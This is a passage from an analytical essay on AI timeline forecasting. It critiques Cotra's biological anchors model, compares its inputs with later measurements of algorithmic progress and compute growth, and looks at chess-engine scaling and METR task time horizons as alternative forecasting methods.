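The comparison shows that matching one of the brain's resources proves nothing by itself. But computation, unlike wattage, is linked to performance. By 2020 researchers had measured neural networks improving in a regular way with more training computation. This is a good reason to forecast computation, but it doesn't make the amount in a brain especially important.

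Yudkowsky also argues that an estimate based on current methods will usually be too high, because the computation needed will fall as knowledge accumulates. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that the computation needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that her rate implies only about a fiftyfold improvement between 2006 and 2021, which would mean that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He considers this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers.

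His last complaint was that AI forecasts always seem to put AGI about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. The clustering Armstrong and Sotala found gives this some support, but a correct forecast might also put AGI thirty years away.

### The replies

Cotra had already answered the point about other designs in her report. She argued that by the time anybody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, made this his main defence of the report, which he valued as a soft upper limit on the date rather than as an attempt to pinpoint it.

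This is a claim about what is sufficient, so more efficient designs can't refute it. But it holds only if the brute-force route works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the design of OpenAI's GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed how they trained and ran them, so his guess about scaling alone has not been tested separately from those changes.

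Karnofsky's defence doesn't cover 2050, the date that most people quoted. Cotra presented it as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons for expecting an earlier date and a later one were about equally strong. A central estimate is a claim about when AI will arrive, and a design that needed less computation would make it wrong.

Karnofsky also denied that Moravec's record was embarrassing. Karnofsky's own median forecast for transformative AI was around 2060. If that was right, Moravec's 1988 forecast of roughly 2010 to 2020 was much better than the usual view at the time, that such AI was too remote to think about.

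The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He thought natural and artificial systems usually differ in efficiency by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and that computation reliably drives progress in AI. If both are true, the report should shift a reader's estimate at least somewhat, though he was unsure how much.

### Which inputs were wrong

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet, because 2050 is far off and the economy isn't doubling every few years. Reviewers in 2025 and 2026 could only compare her inputs with measurements and her date with newer forecasts.

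Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluded that Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms. She had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated 200%, a tripling each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been able to work directly on that narrow task, while nobody could yet work directly on a transformative AI. But algorithms improved faster at the hard tasks, where there was more left to discover. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

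By Epoch AI's figures, total growth was 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in computation with a threefold gain from better algorithms. Alexander compares this total with an expected 3.6-fold, but Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, faster algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half the difference between 2.5 and 10.7, and faster growth in computation accounts for the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to jump before 2025.

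The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Closing that gap would take about 29 years, until 2049, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but about 11 years, until 2031, if it grew 10.7-fold.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. Covering the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take less than 13 years instead of 33. But the faster rate can't last that long, because spending on training would soon reach trillions of dollars.

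The measured rate of algorithmic progress also makes Yudkowsky's argument about 2006 look stronger. At threefold a year, 15 years of progress is a factor of 14 million instead of 50. He was right to be suspicious of that input, though he didn't predict the rate.

Better growth figures explain only part of the shift to earlier dates. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) reruns the model with new inputs. In the original model, AI could do all economically useful work by about 2040. Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved this date to late 2034.

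The update also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. The new figure comes from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and a calculation of how much more computation full automation would take. According to the update, the 2.5% is hard to base on evidence. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and combining it with the growth figures gave late 2028. The requirement, which nobody can measure, still affected the date more than the growth figures did.

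Another weakness is how Cotra adjusted for the inefficiency of machines. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* reports this criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that AI used computation about 300 times less efficiently than a brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020. Someone using them in 2000 would have reached nearly the same computing requirement for the algorithms of that year. Twenty years of progress at Cotra's own rate would then have cut that requirement about 250-fold by 2020, which contradicts her estimate.

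*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the whole method failed, not just one input. Averaging several estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the estimates are unrelated to the answer, as in the essay's example of the nematodes. The essay also claims that a change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computation when the model runs instead of when it trains. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the error in Cotra's date.

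The nematode example is weaker than it seems, because the evolution anchor had only a 10% weight and, as Alexander notes, removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. The essay is right, though, that this doesn't show the remaining anchor is a good one.

The same framework could produce a much earlier date. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn used his own inputs and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for using single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress when both were uncertain. Using a range for each would have raised the probability of early dates above her 8%.

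### Chess

A forecaster can forecast AI without brain estimates by measuring how its performance rises with resources and extending that relationship. This method had an early success in chess, where programs can earn ratings on the same Elo scale as human players. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three-quarters of the points.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of Belle, a chess machine he helped build, play one another while looking different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra move by one side added about 200 rating points on average. Searching one move deeper takes roughly six times as much computation, so ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of search speed. The gains shrank with depth, however, from more than 300 points for the fifth move to about 120 for the ninth.

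Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues used this relationship in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). Their machine Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions per second and was rated about 2,550. They planned a successor that would examine a billion per second, and they expected it to play at about 3,400, far above any human. They thought it might beat the world champion as early as 1992.

Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov by one point over six games in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second, 286 times as many as Deep Thought, enough to search about 3.2 moves deeper. Its rating should have been about 3,180 if each extra move added 200 points, or about 2,930 if each added 120, the smaller gain found at greater depth. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, and such a close match suggests that Deep Blue's was not much higher, so the 120-point figure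 would have given the better forecast.

The forecast was five years too early, partly because the faster machine took longer to build than its designers had hoped. But they knew what performance they needed, because the whole task was to beat the champion, whose rating was public and on the same scale as the machine's. This gave the forecast a known threshold, which forecasts of AGI lack.

### Task time horizons

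The closest equivalent for general AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives a collection of tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

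| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling.

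The growth rate is much less certain. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards but every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. This limits forecasting because models are now approaching the horizons that forecasters care about most. Measuring those horizons reliably would require longer tasks, which are expensive to collect because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one.

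METR's graph also differs from the chess one because it plots performance against the date, not against a resource. The trend combines growth in computation, spending and research staff, and it could slow if growth in any of them slowed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the trend to slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, and it expected training computation and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future.

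### How long a horizon is enough

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster still has to choose the horizon at which AI could do the job. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets the threshold at 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month, at which point AI research might speed up substantially. That threshold was four years away with a doubling time of 170 days, but would have been less than three years away with a doubling time of four months.

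Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, he cut the time horizon he requires for it from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, the change brings the forecast date forward by only about six months.

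The table shows how long it would take to reach different thresholds from a horizon of 16 hours, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One year | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| Three years | 25 months | 34 months | 55 months |

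The thresholds differ by a factor of 36, compared with 13 orders of magnitude for Cotra's anchors. Measuring performance seems to have made the unknown requirement much less important. With a threshold of a year or more, the choice of doubling time matters more than the choice of threshold.

Forecasters have arguments for thresholds at both ends of the table. Alexander points out that companies can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year, and that work can continue even though many employees leave within a year. But somebody has to divide the project and notice when the parts don't fit together, and this may be the hardest work to automate.

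The small effect of changing the threshold also depends on the trend continuing and on METR's tasks being representative of the job. The tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Programmers at work also have to figure out what their colleagues want and deal with old code that nobody fully understands. If the job therefore required a horizon ten times as long, reaching it would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling.

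A fixed handicap of this kind is the milder possibility. AI could also be improving more slowly at real jobs than at test tasks, which would widen the gap every year. If the horizon on test tasks was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a year in mid-2028. If the horizon for real work started at the same level but doubled every eight months, it would reach a year in late 2030.
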